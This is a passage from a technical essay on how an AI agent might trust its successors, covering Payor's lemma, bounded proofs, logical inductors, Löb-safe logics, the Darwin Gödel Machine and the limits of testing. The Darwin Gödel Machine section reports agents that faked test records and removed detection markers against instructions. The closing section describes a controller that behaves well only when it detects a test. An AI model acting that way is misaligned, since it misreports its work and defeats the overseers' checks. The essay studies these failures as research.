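If S is sound, this rule leads to safe successors. The agent has proved Good(Y), so Y takes the chocolate and every successor that Y accepts is provably good. Because S is sound, that successor is in fact good, and the same argument applies to the next one. The designers can make this argument from outside, but the agent cannot. It has proved only that a proof of safety will exist at every step, a weaker standard than in earlier proposals. This resembles the changed licence for Weaver's machine, under which □A permits whatever A permits.

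Payor does not discuss budgets, but the rule extends easily to a successor with a larger one. Let the successor accept Y if it finds a proof of Good(Y) of at most n characters. The parent then has to prove

∀Y (□_n Good(Y) → □Good(Y)).

Any proof of at most n characters is a proof, so this is also trivial. One fixed argument covers every n, so a parent with room for that argument and the digits of n could approve a successor with a much larger budget. The parent could similarly approve a successor with new sensors if Good required each of the successor's actions to be provably safe given whatever the successor observes.

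A successor with stronger axioms is harder to approve. If it reasons in S + A, the parent needs to show that whenever S + A proves Good(Y), S proves it too. There is generally no reason to expect this, since the purpose of the new axiom is to prove more.

Payor describes another successor that the rule rejects, which accepts Y if it proves that a proof of Good(Y) exists, without having the proof itself. To approve this successor, the parent would need □□Good(Y) → □Good(Y) for every Y. By Löb's theorem, S would then prove □Good(Y) for every Y, including those that refuse chocolate. Payor calls the method brittle because it depends on adding a box exactly where the successor is about to search for a proof.

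The method also fails the button test. Suppose that Good(X) now means that X presses the button or passes the task to a successor that is provably good. Let W be a program that always waits and hands over to a copy of itself. Then S proves

Good(W) ↔ □Good(W).

This is Henkin's sentence, which S proves by Löb's theorem. An agent using this rule would therefore accept W, and the button would never be pressed. S can be sound here, and "Good(W)" is true by the definition. The problem is that each program in the chain counts as good only because the next one does. In the chocolate problem, each program must also do something itself, so whether it counts as good still depends on what happens.

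Payor suspected that Löb's theorem causes trouble when a proof of fixed length must show that future proofs of any length can be trusted, but had no clear explanation of why the theorem causes no trouble when each length has its own proof. A possible explanation from Critch's argument is that those separate proofs are too long for the limits they cover.

### Payor's lemma

Payor had earlier found a way to prove cooperation without Löb's theorem. Critch published it in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023).

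**Payor's lemma.** If S ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then S ⊢ x.

1. S ⊢ x → (□x → x), because a true statement follows from anything.
2. S ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), by conditions 1 and 2 applied to line 1.
3. S ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, by supposition.
4. S ⊢ □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. S ⊢ □(□x → x), by condition 1 applied to line 4.
6. S ⊢ x, from lines 3 and 5.

Löb's theorem would give x directly from line 4, but this proof does not need it. The proof also doesn't need the diagonal lemma or the third provability condition, □φ → □□φ. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) points out that Payor's lemma therefore holds in every normal modal logic, including those in which Löb's theorem fails.

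In Critch's follow-up, *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), x stands for "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x means that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it will. The lemma's supposition is that the group cooperates if it verifies that it is trustworthy, and its conclusion is that the group does cooperate.

Critch used the lemma to prove cooperation among three agents, each of which may reason in a different extension of PA. An agent cooperates if it can prove "if all of us prove that everyone cooperates, then everyone cooperates". The proof takes about 6 lines, while one that first proves Löb's theorem takes about 18. The argument uses only what all three systems prove, so in a group with a parent and a successor that has stronger axioms, the successor's additional axioms contribute nothing to the proof.

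For ordinary provability, Payor's lemma applies to the same sentences as Löb's theorem, because S proves that □(□x → x) is equivalent to □x, which makes the suppositions of the two results equivalent. Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, noted the close relationship in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) and also warned that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile. Even if an agent is confident that two proof systems are both sound, its choice between them can determine whether cooperation happens. This is a serious weakness when a successor has stronger axioms than its parent. Demski was mainly interested in the lemma because it might carry over to reasoning with probabilities.

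### Payor's lemma with limits on proof length

In the discussion of the 2023 post, Critch conjectured a bounded version. Suppose S has a short proof that x is equivalent to "there is a long proof that if x has a short proof, then x". Then x has a proof of medium length. Critch had not yet worked out the lengths, but they can be estimated from the properties of bounded proofs in the 2016 paper.

Let s be the limit for a short proof and ℓ the limit for a long one. Suppose that S proves

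□_ℓ (□_s x → x) → x

in h characters. Let c be an overhead large enough for the routine steps and for writing down x, s and ℓ. In line 2, a proof of x with at most s characters becomes a proof of □_s x → x with at most s + c, which has to fit within ℓ. Line 4 takes about h + c characters, which also has to fit within ℓ. In line 5, S verifies that the proof from line 4 exists, which takes up to E(h + c) characters. The proof of x therefore has about

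E(h + c) + h + c

characters. If h + c is 2,000 and E(m) = 10m, this is 22,000 characters, even if ℓ is a million. On this count, the conjecture holds if ℓ is greater than both s and h by at least the overhead.

The proof still has to include one check, but only of a proof that has already been written out. Critch's bounded Löb theorem also requires S to show in general that it can check proofs efficiently. Establishing this took up most of the Lean development. A bounded Payor's lemma might need only part of that work.

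However, an agent that uses this rule can be exploited if ℓ exceeds s by too much. Suppose the agent cooperates when it finds a proof, at most ℓ characters long, of "if everyone's cooperation has a proof of at most s characters, then everyone cooperates". Suppose also that its opponent always defects, and that this has a short proof in S from the opponent's code. A proof of everyone's cooperation with at most s characters would then give a contradiction in S only slightly longer than s. If the agent can prove within ℓ characters that S has no contradiction of that length, it has proved the quoted sentence by showing that its "if" condition is false, so it cooperates with a defector.

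Pudlák's constructions provide such a consistency proof when ℓ is a large enough multiple of s. To be safe, ℓ therefore has to be slightly larger than s but smaller than the length needed to prove consistency up to about s. The problem does not arise without length limits, because S cannot prove its own consistency at all. The great length of consistency proofs prevents a parent from giving blanket trust, but here it would also protect the parent from approving a dangerous successor.

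A comment in the same discussion sketched an agent that reverses the two limits. For each i up to its budget, agent A looks for a proof of at most i characters that "if there is a proof of at most i + C characters that A cooperates, then B cooperates", where C is a constant. The idea is that once A has found such a proof, proving that A will cooperate takes only C more characters.

Two of these agents, A and B, can cooperate. Suppose there is a proof of at most i + C characters that A cooperates. Then the statement "if B's cooperation has a proof, A cooperates" has a proof that is only slightly longer, because "A cooperates" is already proved. B finds this longer proof later in its search and cooperates. The whole argument is short, so A finds it and cooperates too. The two budgets can differ, as long as both are large enough.

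However, the constant C is probably too small. A proof that A cooperates must verify that an i-character proof exists, which can take E(i) characters. If E(i) is larger than i + C, A may cooperate even though no proof of its cooperation fits in i + C characters, so B is not guaranteed to cooperate. Replacing i + C with slightly more than E(i) would restore the guarantee if S is sound. The weaker agent's budget would then have to be at least roughly E(c·log n) for some constant c, where n is the stronger agent's budget. Critch's theorem on unequal budgets has a similar condition, but this argument does not use Löb's theorem.

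Duclaux and colleagues include a related agent, CIMCIC, in their Lean development. It cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that "if CIMCIC cooperates, its opponent cooperates". When CIMCIC cooperates, both this implication and its first half are true, so its opponent also cooperates and CIMCIC cannot be exploited. This guarantee needs no second limit. CIMCIC's outcome against CupodBot is still undecided because it raises the same open question about short consistency proofs as FairBot_k's undecided pairing.

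## Replacing proof with probability, other logics or testing, 2013 to 2026

In the approaches described so far, the parent has to prove something about its successor before handing over control. Many researchers doubt that this is necessary. When people make plans that depend on their own future decisions, they extrapolate from experience without proving anything about how they reason. If a machine could do the same, nobody would need to find the threshold in Critch's theorem. Researchers have tried replacing certainty with probability, weakening the logic behind Löb's theorem, and testing successors instead of proving theorems about them.

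### A language that contains its own probabilities

The soundness schema stands in for a statement that arithmetic cannot express, because Tarski showed that no such language can define its own truth. In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász found that a language can come close to doing so if, instead of a predicate for "true", it has a symbol for the probability that the system itself assigns to each sentence. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called this result a loophole in Tarski's theorem.

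Write P(φ) for the probability that the system assigns to φ, and Pr(φ) for the expression inside the language that refers to this number. The *reflection principle* states that, for all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

The system is therefore certain that Pr(φ) lies in every open interval that contains P(φ). Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, also gives a principle in the other direction, that if P(a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b) is above 0, then P(φ) is between a and b. This follows from the first principle, because if P(φ) were above b, for example, the system would be certain that Pr(φ) is above b.

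Yudkowsky's example shows why the intervals matter. Let W be the sentence "Pr(W) < 0.3".

- If P(W) were below 0.3, the system would be certain of this, and therefore certain of W. P(W) would then be 1.
- If P(W) were above 0.3, the system would be certain that W is false, and P(W) would be 0.
- P(W) must therefore be exactly 0.3.

The reflection principle makes the system certain only that Pr(W) lies in intervals such as 0.2999 to 0.3001. If the system also knew that the value was exactly 0.3, it could conclude that W is false, and the paradox would return. Instead, it can assign 30% probability to the value being slightly below 0.3 and 70% to its being 0.3 or slightly above, which agrees with P(W) = 0.3. A reply in the discussion compared this limit to programming, where it is unwise to rely on exact equality between decimal numbers.

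The proof that such a P exists uses a fixed-point theorem and gives no way to compute P. Yudkowsky also warned that nobody had yet shown how an agent could use P to approve a successor.

Readers soon found that the principle is too weak to guarantee good decisions. In one reader's example, G is the sentence "Pr(G) < 0.1", so P(G) is 0.1. Action A yields 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while action B always yields 5. A seems to be worth 9, because G is false with probability 0.9. But the agent evaluates each action by what would follow if it took that action, and under the reflection principle it can be certain that it will take B. Taking A then has probability zero, and the principle barely constrains beliefs conditional on such an event. The agent can believe that G would probably be true if it took A, which makes A worth less than 5, so it takes B as it expected.

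### How procrastination returned

Christiano's logic also fails the test of the procrastination paradox, in which each agent leaves a button for a later agent to press. The Alignment Forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* demonstrates the failure with a related device called a *reflective oracle*. The oracle answers whether a program outputs 1 with more than a given probability, even if the program itself consults the oracle. When the program's probability of outputting 1 equals the given number, the oracle may answer at random.

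Let Lᵢ be the statement that agent i or some later agent presses the button. Agent i must press it if the probability of Lᵢ₊₁ is below 1, and otherwise may choose whether to press.

1. Suppose that some Lᵢ has a probability below 1. Lᵢ₊₁ is at most as probable as Lᵢ, so its probability is also below 1.
2. Agent i therefore has to press, which gives Lᵢ a probability of 1 and contradicts the supposition.
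3. So every Lᵢ has probability 1, and no agent has to press.

The oracle can report without contradiction that every agent waits and that the button will certainly be pressed. Formal proof has a similar problem. Yudkowsky recorded a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about infinite sequences of theories that extend PA and each prove the next one sound. Such theories are true only in nonstandard models, where the button can be pressed at a time later than every ordinary number.

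One commenter noted that the agents' reasoning has no base case, and that a finite universe would supply one. Another found the paradox hard to take seriously because so many methods of reasoning break down in infinite situations. Fallenstein suggested requiring utility to be continuous, so that sufficiently late actions make almost no difference. This would give an agent a reason to press early, but it would rule out some values that people might hold. Someone asked in reply whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually died out could ever last long enough to be almost as good as one that existed forever. Anyone who answers no does not have continuous utility.

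### Logical induction

Christiano's P is a fixed set of probabilities that no program can compute. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes probabilities that a program can compute and revise as it learns more mathematics. Its model is a market. A theorem prover for a formal system S releases theorems day by day. On day n, the reasoner sets a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 dollar for a share in each sentence φ. The share pays 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as the probability of φ.

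A *trader* is a program that decides on each day n what to buy and sell at the current prices. It must choose its trades in time polynomial in n, and the trades must vary continuously with the prices. Its possible gains and losses are those under any assignment of truth values that the theorems released so far have not excluded. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without bound. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no such trader exploits its prices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the work, states the main theorem that for every such theorem prover, a computable sequence of prices meets this criterion.

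The algorithm simulates a growing number of traders, limits what each can lose and combines them into one. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, so its total gain never exceeds 1 dollar. Trades have to be continuous so that Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees such prices exist.

Market prices come to reflect patterns before the theorem prover confirms them. For example, if no fast program can predict distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents, because traders could profit in the long run from any other stable price. The market also prices sentences about its own prices, such as "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 80 cents". Traders would buy if the price were clearly below 80 cents, because the sentence would be true, and sell if the price were clearly above, because the sentence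 would be false. The price therefore approaches 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.

Logical inductors also avoid the long certificates that Pudlák's lower bound requires, because they can believe that S has no short contradiction without proving it. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability an inductor assigns to S having no contradiction of up to f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n grows. The same holds for any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, so an inductor that receives theorems of PA can come to believe that ZFC has no contradiction up to enormous lengths.

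Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that a program that assumed every theory was consistent until it found a contradiction would also pass this test. But such a program would treat an inconsistent theory as consistent for a very long time. For any efficiently listed sequence of inconsistent theories, an inductor's probability that the nth theory is inconsistent approaches 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to find. Its probability that PA has no contradiction of *any* length stays strictly between 0 and 1, because the axioms neither prove nor disprove that statement.

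In the dam example, consistency is enough when a finite calculation can decide whether an opening is safe. A parent with these probabilities could therefore come to trust a successor's proofs, even if the successor had a larger budget or stronger axioms. The parent would rely on accumulated evidence instead of a proof.

### The self-trust theorem

The closest counterpart to the soundness schema concerns the inductor's own future prices. It requires four sequences:

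- f(n) is a later day, so f(n) > n, and a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n).
- φ_n is a sentence that a program can write down in time polynomial in n.
- p_n is a rational probability, which may depend continuously on the prices up to day n through an efficiently computable rule.
- δ_n is a positive rational number that a program can compute in time polynomial in n.

The variable I_n measures whether the later price of φ_n, P_f(n)(φ_n), exceeds p_n. It is 0 if the price is at most p_n, 1 if the price exceeds p_n by at least δ_n, and rises linearly in between. The indicator 1(φ_n) is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false, and E_n denotes the inductor's expected value on day n.

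**Self-trust theorem.** For every logical inductor and all such sequences,

E_n(1(φ_n) · I_n) ≳ p_n · E_n(I_n),

where ≳ means that any amount by which the left-hand side falls short of the right tends to zero as n grows.

Suppose that φ_n is "an opening of 40 is safe on day n", p_n is 0.95, and the parent expects I_n to be 0.2, meaning it sees roughly a 20% chance that its later self will be more than 95% confident in this opening. By the theorem, the parent must assign a probability of about 0.19 or more to the case where its later self is confident and the opening is safe. Given that later confidence, the parent considers the opening at least 95% likely to be safe, even if it currently considers it unsafe.

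Because I_n rises gradually, paradoxical sentences do not make the theorem false. Let φ_n be the sentence "the price of φ_n on day f(n) will be below 0.5", and let p_n be 0.5. If φ_n is true, I_n is 0, and if φ_n is false, 1(φ_n) is 0. Either way, the left-hand side is 0. The theorem then requires E_n(I_n) to approach 0, which means that the inductor expects its later price to stay very close to 0.5. With a sharp cutoff at 0.5, the theorem would be false, because the later price could often land just above the cutoff.

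### What self-trust leaves out

The theorem guarantees nothing about any particular day. An inductor remains an inductor if someone changes its prices on finitely many days, so its probabilities could be absurd for the first trillion days. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their guarantees are asymptotic, with poor convergence bounds, and that the algorithm is impractical. Critch's theorem also has an unknown threshold, but an agent that finds the proof it seeks can check it. An inductor has no comparable way to tell that its trust in its later self has become reliable.

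The theorem is also weak for rare events, because turning it into a statement about conditional probability requires dividing by E_n(I_n). If E_n(I_n) is 0.001 and the remaining error is 0.01, the theorem implies nothing about what the parent should believe once its later self becomes confident.

The successor in the theorem is the same inductor on a later day. It has run for longer and seen more theorems, which resembles having a larger proof budget, but it uses the same algorithm on theorems from the same system. The theorem does not cover a successor that computes its probabilities by another method or learns from a stronger system. Trusting that ZFC is consistent for proofs up to some length also differs from trusting the probabilities of an inductor that reasons in ZFC.

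An inductor only forms beliefs, so an agent that uses one still needs a rule for making decisions. If the agent discounts the future, the stakes of a choice made on day n shrink as n grows. The inductor's error shrinks too, but the theorem does not establish which shrinks faster. The error could therefore remain larger than the difference in value between a good successor and a bad one.

In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Demski proposed looking for tiling theorems for agents inspired by updateless decision theory, in which an agent commits to the policy that looks best in advance instead of choosing again after each observation. Demski defines a set of properties as tiling if, whenever a predecessor and its successor both have them, no self-modification will remove them. Demski regards tiling as part of the broader question of when one intelligence can trust another, which also covers people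 deciding whether to trust an AI system. According to the *understanding trust project update*, four people joined the project in spring 2025, and two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became co-authors of Demski's paper *Understanding Trust*.

For 2026, Demski proposed a model with two logical inductors, according to *Abram Demski*, a page on the website of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. One inductor represents the progress of human science and philosophy, and the other represents the progress of AI. The project is about when one inductor should trust the other, a case the self-trust theorem leaves out. According to a later MATS description, the hope is that this research will eventually produce advice for engineers who build AI systems. The description also covers a more speculative project that tries to guess this advice ahead of time, so that researchers can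 test ideas on current systems.

### Giving up a provability condition

Löb's theorem depends on the three provability conditions and on self-reference, so a logic without one of these might avoid it. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, applied this idea to logics of knowledge and belief. Most such logics assume that whatever the agent knows is true, so Kφ → φ holds for every φ, where Kφ means "the agent knows φ". They usually also contain the three conditions, with K in place of the box. If the agent can also reason about self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem applies and the agent knows every sentence, including false ones.

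Ahrenbach drops the third condition, under which an agent that knows φ also knows that it knows φ. Logicians of knowledge call this *positive introspection*. The new logic also replaces the corresponding condition for belief with a weaker one, under which an agent that believes φ does not also believe that it fails to know φ. The drawback is that agents do not always know what they know, but Ahrenbach considers this realistic for people, and for machines with incomplete information about the world.

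The change blocks Löb's argument but not a shorter paradox, a version of one David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. Let D be the sentence "the agent does not know D".

1. D ↔ ¬KD, by the definition of D.
2. KD → D, because knowledge is true.
3. ¬KD, because by lines 1 and 2, KD would imply its own negation.
4. D, from lines 1 and 3.
5. KD, by the first provability condition applied to line 4. This contradicts line 3.

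This argument does not use the third condition. Ahrenbach's logic of knowledge keeps everything the argument does use except D. Its axioms do not supply sentences like D, but Ahrenbach argues that a logic for humanlike agents should be able to express them. If Ahrenbach's logic of knowledge could express them, it would be inconsistent.

This argument does not apply to the belief operator because the logic does not assume Bφ → φ. But a parent needs that assumption to infer that its successor's conclusion is true. The approach also cannot help an agent that relies on proofs in PA or a stronger system, because the third condition is a theorem for such systems and cannot be dropped. Ahrenbach describes the approach as a complement to Critch's, which uses Löb's theorem to get agents to cooperate. Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents with the weaker logic would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma,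 as a question for later research.

### Soundness as a belief outside the logic

The LessWrong post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* keeps the logic unchanged and moves the parent's trust outside it. Symbols in a formal system do not refer to anything until someone interprets them, and the system cannot guarantee that the interpretation is right. A chess program written without the castling rule will draw false conclusions about some positions, even if every step follows its rules. The post concludes that every agent must already hold a belief, outside its logic, that its reasoning applies to the world. The agent can test this belief and revise it if it fails. Since the belief covers all proofs in the logic, the agent can accept a successor's proof as readily as its own.

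A commenter replied that one could write the outside belief down as an axiom. An agent with this axiom could trust successors that reason in S but not a copy of itself, as in the chains of ever weaker systems. The commenter also asked how the proposed agent would behave differently from the one that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had studied.

In the longer exchange in *escaping the loebian obstacle*, the post's author answered that the agent would reason as before but would no longer be required to prove its own soundness. The author added that the successor's beliefs would not matter as long as it output only valid proofs in S. The commenter did not see how this avoided the original result, and said that one might as well solve the problem by forgetting Löb's theorem.

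The author's answer works for a successor that only supplies proofs, such as an assistant whose work the parent will use, but not for one that must choose its own successor. That choice depends on the successor's outside belief as well as its proofs, so the parent needs some reason to expect the belief to lead to good choices. The author suggests looking for this reason in experience. Many self-modifying systems now rely on experience in the form of tests.

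### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes its code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that tests its changes instead. The system consists of programs that use a language model to write and edit code, including their own.

The system starts with one agent and builds an archive. In each round it selects parents from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. Each parent examines its record on earlier tasks and writes a modified version of itself, which the system then tests on programming problems. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it. Keeping weaker agents lets a line score lower for a time before a larger improvement. The agents cannot change the procedure that maintains the archive and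 selects parents, and the underlying language model also stays the same.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the test problems from SWE-bench, which asks programs to fix real faults in open-source software, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of problems in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains came from better editing tools and working methods that the agents wrote for themselves.

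Some agents also claimed to have run tests on their code when they had not, and produced fake records of the results. The researchers then had the system try to reduce such fabrications, using markers in the agents' records to detect them. One agent scored well by removing the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the checking program found no fabrications even though the agent had not solved the problem. A proof that the agent's reports were accurate would have ruled this out, if someone had first defined accuracy correctly.

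Other systems come closer to the original Gödel machine in some respects. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its *clade*, meaning the agent and its descendants. This accounts for the agent's ability to produce good successors, which its own test score may not reflect. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. A bad change in these systems can therefore affect how they make later changes.

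Testing and proof can also work together. Amin argues that advances in verification and language models are a reason to reconsider requiring proofs for self-modification. The Lean development by Duclaux and colleagues supports the practical side of this argument, since AI agents wrote most of its code. But making proofs easier to write does not remove the Löbian obstacle to proving that all of a successor's future proofs will be correct.

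### When learning guarantees survive self-modification

A test score is useful only if it predicts performance on new cases. Statistical learning theory gives conditions under which it does, and *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) examines whether they still hold when an agent keeps rewriting itself. That depends on *capacity*, which measures how flexible a family of models is. One standard measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. A family with high capacity can fit almost any data, including noise, so a good fit is weak evidence of good performance on new cases.

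The paper proves that guarantees that hold for every possible source of data still hold after self-modification exactly when a single bound limits the capacity of every model the agent could reach. Limiting each model separately is not enough, because the limits could rise without bound. Without a common bound, an agent can make a series of changes that each look like an improvement and end up unable to learn a task it could have learned before. The proposed safeguard accepts a change only if it improves results on held-out data by a sufficient margin and keeps capacity below a limit set by the amount of data.

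For example, if the number of examples needed is roughly d/ε², where d is the VC dimension and ε the acceptable error, then a dimension of 1,000 and an error of 1% require about 10 million examples. Constants and the required level of confidence change this figure, but doubling the dimension still doubles the data needed. After ten doublings, the agent would need about 10 billion examples.

The result limits only what a designer can guarantee. Large neural networks often perform well on new data even when their capacity is too high for these guarantees to be useful. A designer who allows capacity to grow may therefore still get a good successor, but must rely on assumptions about the data or on further tests. The theorem also covers only accuracy on a task, not whether a successor will pursue the right goal.

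### What tests cannot show about a more capable successor

Tests cannot establish the very low failure rates that Fallenstein thought a long series of rewrites would need. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the risk is below one in 100 billion would therefore take about 300 billion failure-free tests. The tests would also have to resemble the situations the successor will face. A more capable successor may find options the tester never considered, so the tester cannot know which situations to include.

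The tester also has to recognise a failure. This is easy at the dam, because a flood is visible, but much harder if the successor's output is a design for the next successor or a plan whose effects will take years to appear. The tester could ask another AI system to judge the output, but would then need a reason to trust that system.

Even a tester who can recognise every failure may be misled if the successor can distinguish a test from real use. Suppose one controller always keeps the river within its banks, while another does so only when it detects a test. If the second controller detects every test, the two will produce identical results however many tests are run. To tell them apart, the tester would have to examine how the controllers work or make the tests indistinguishable from real use, and the latter becomes harder as the successor becomes more capable than the tester.
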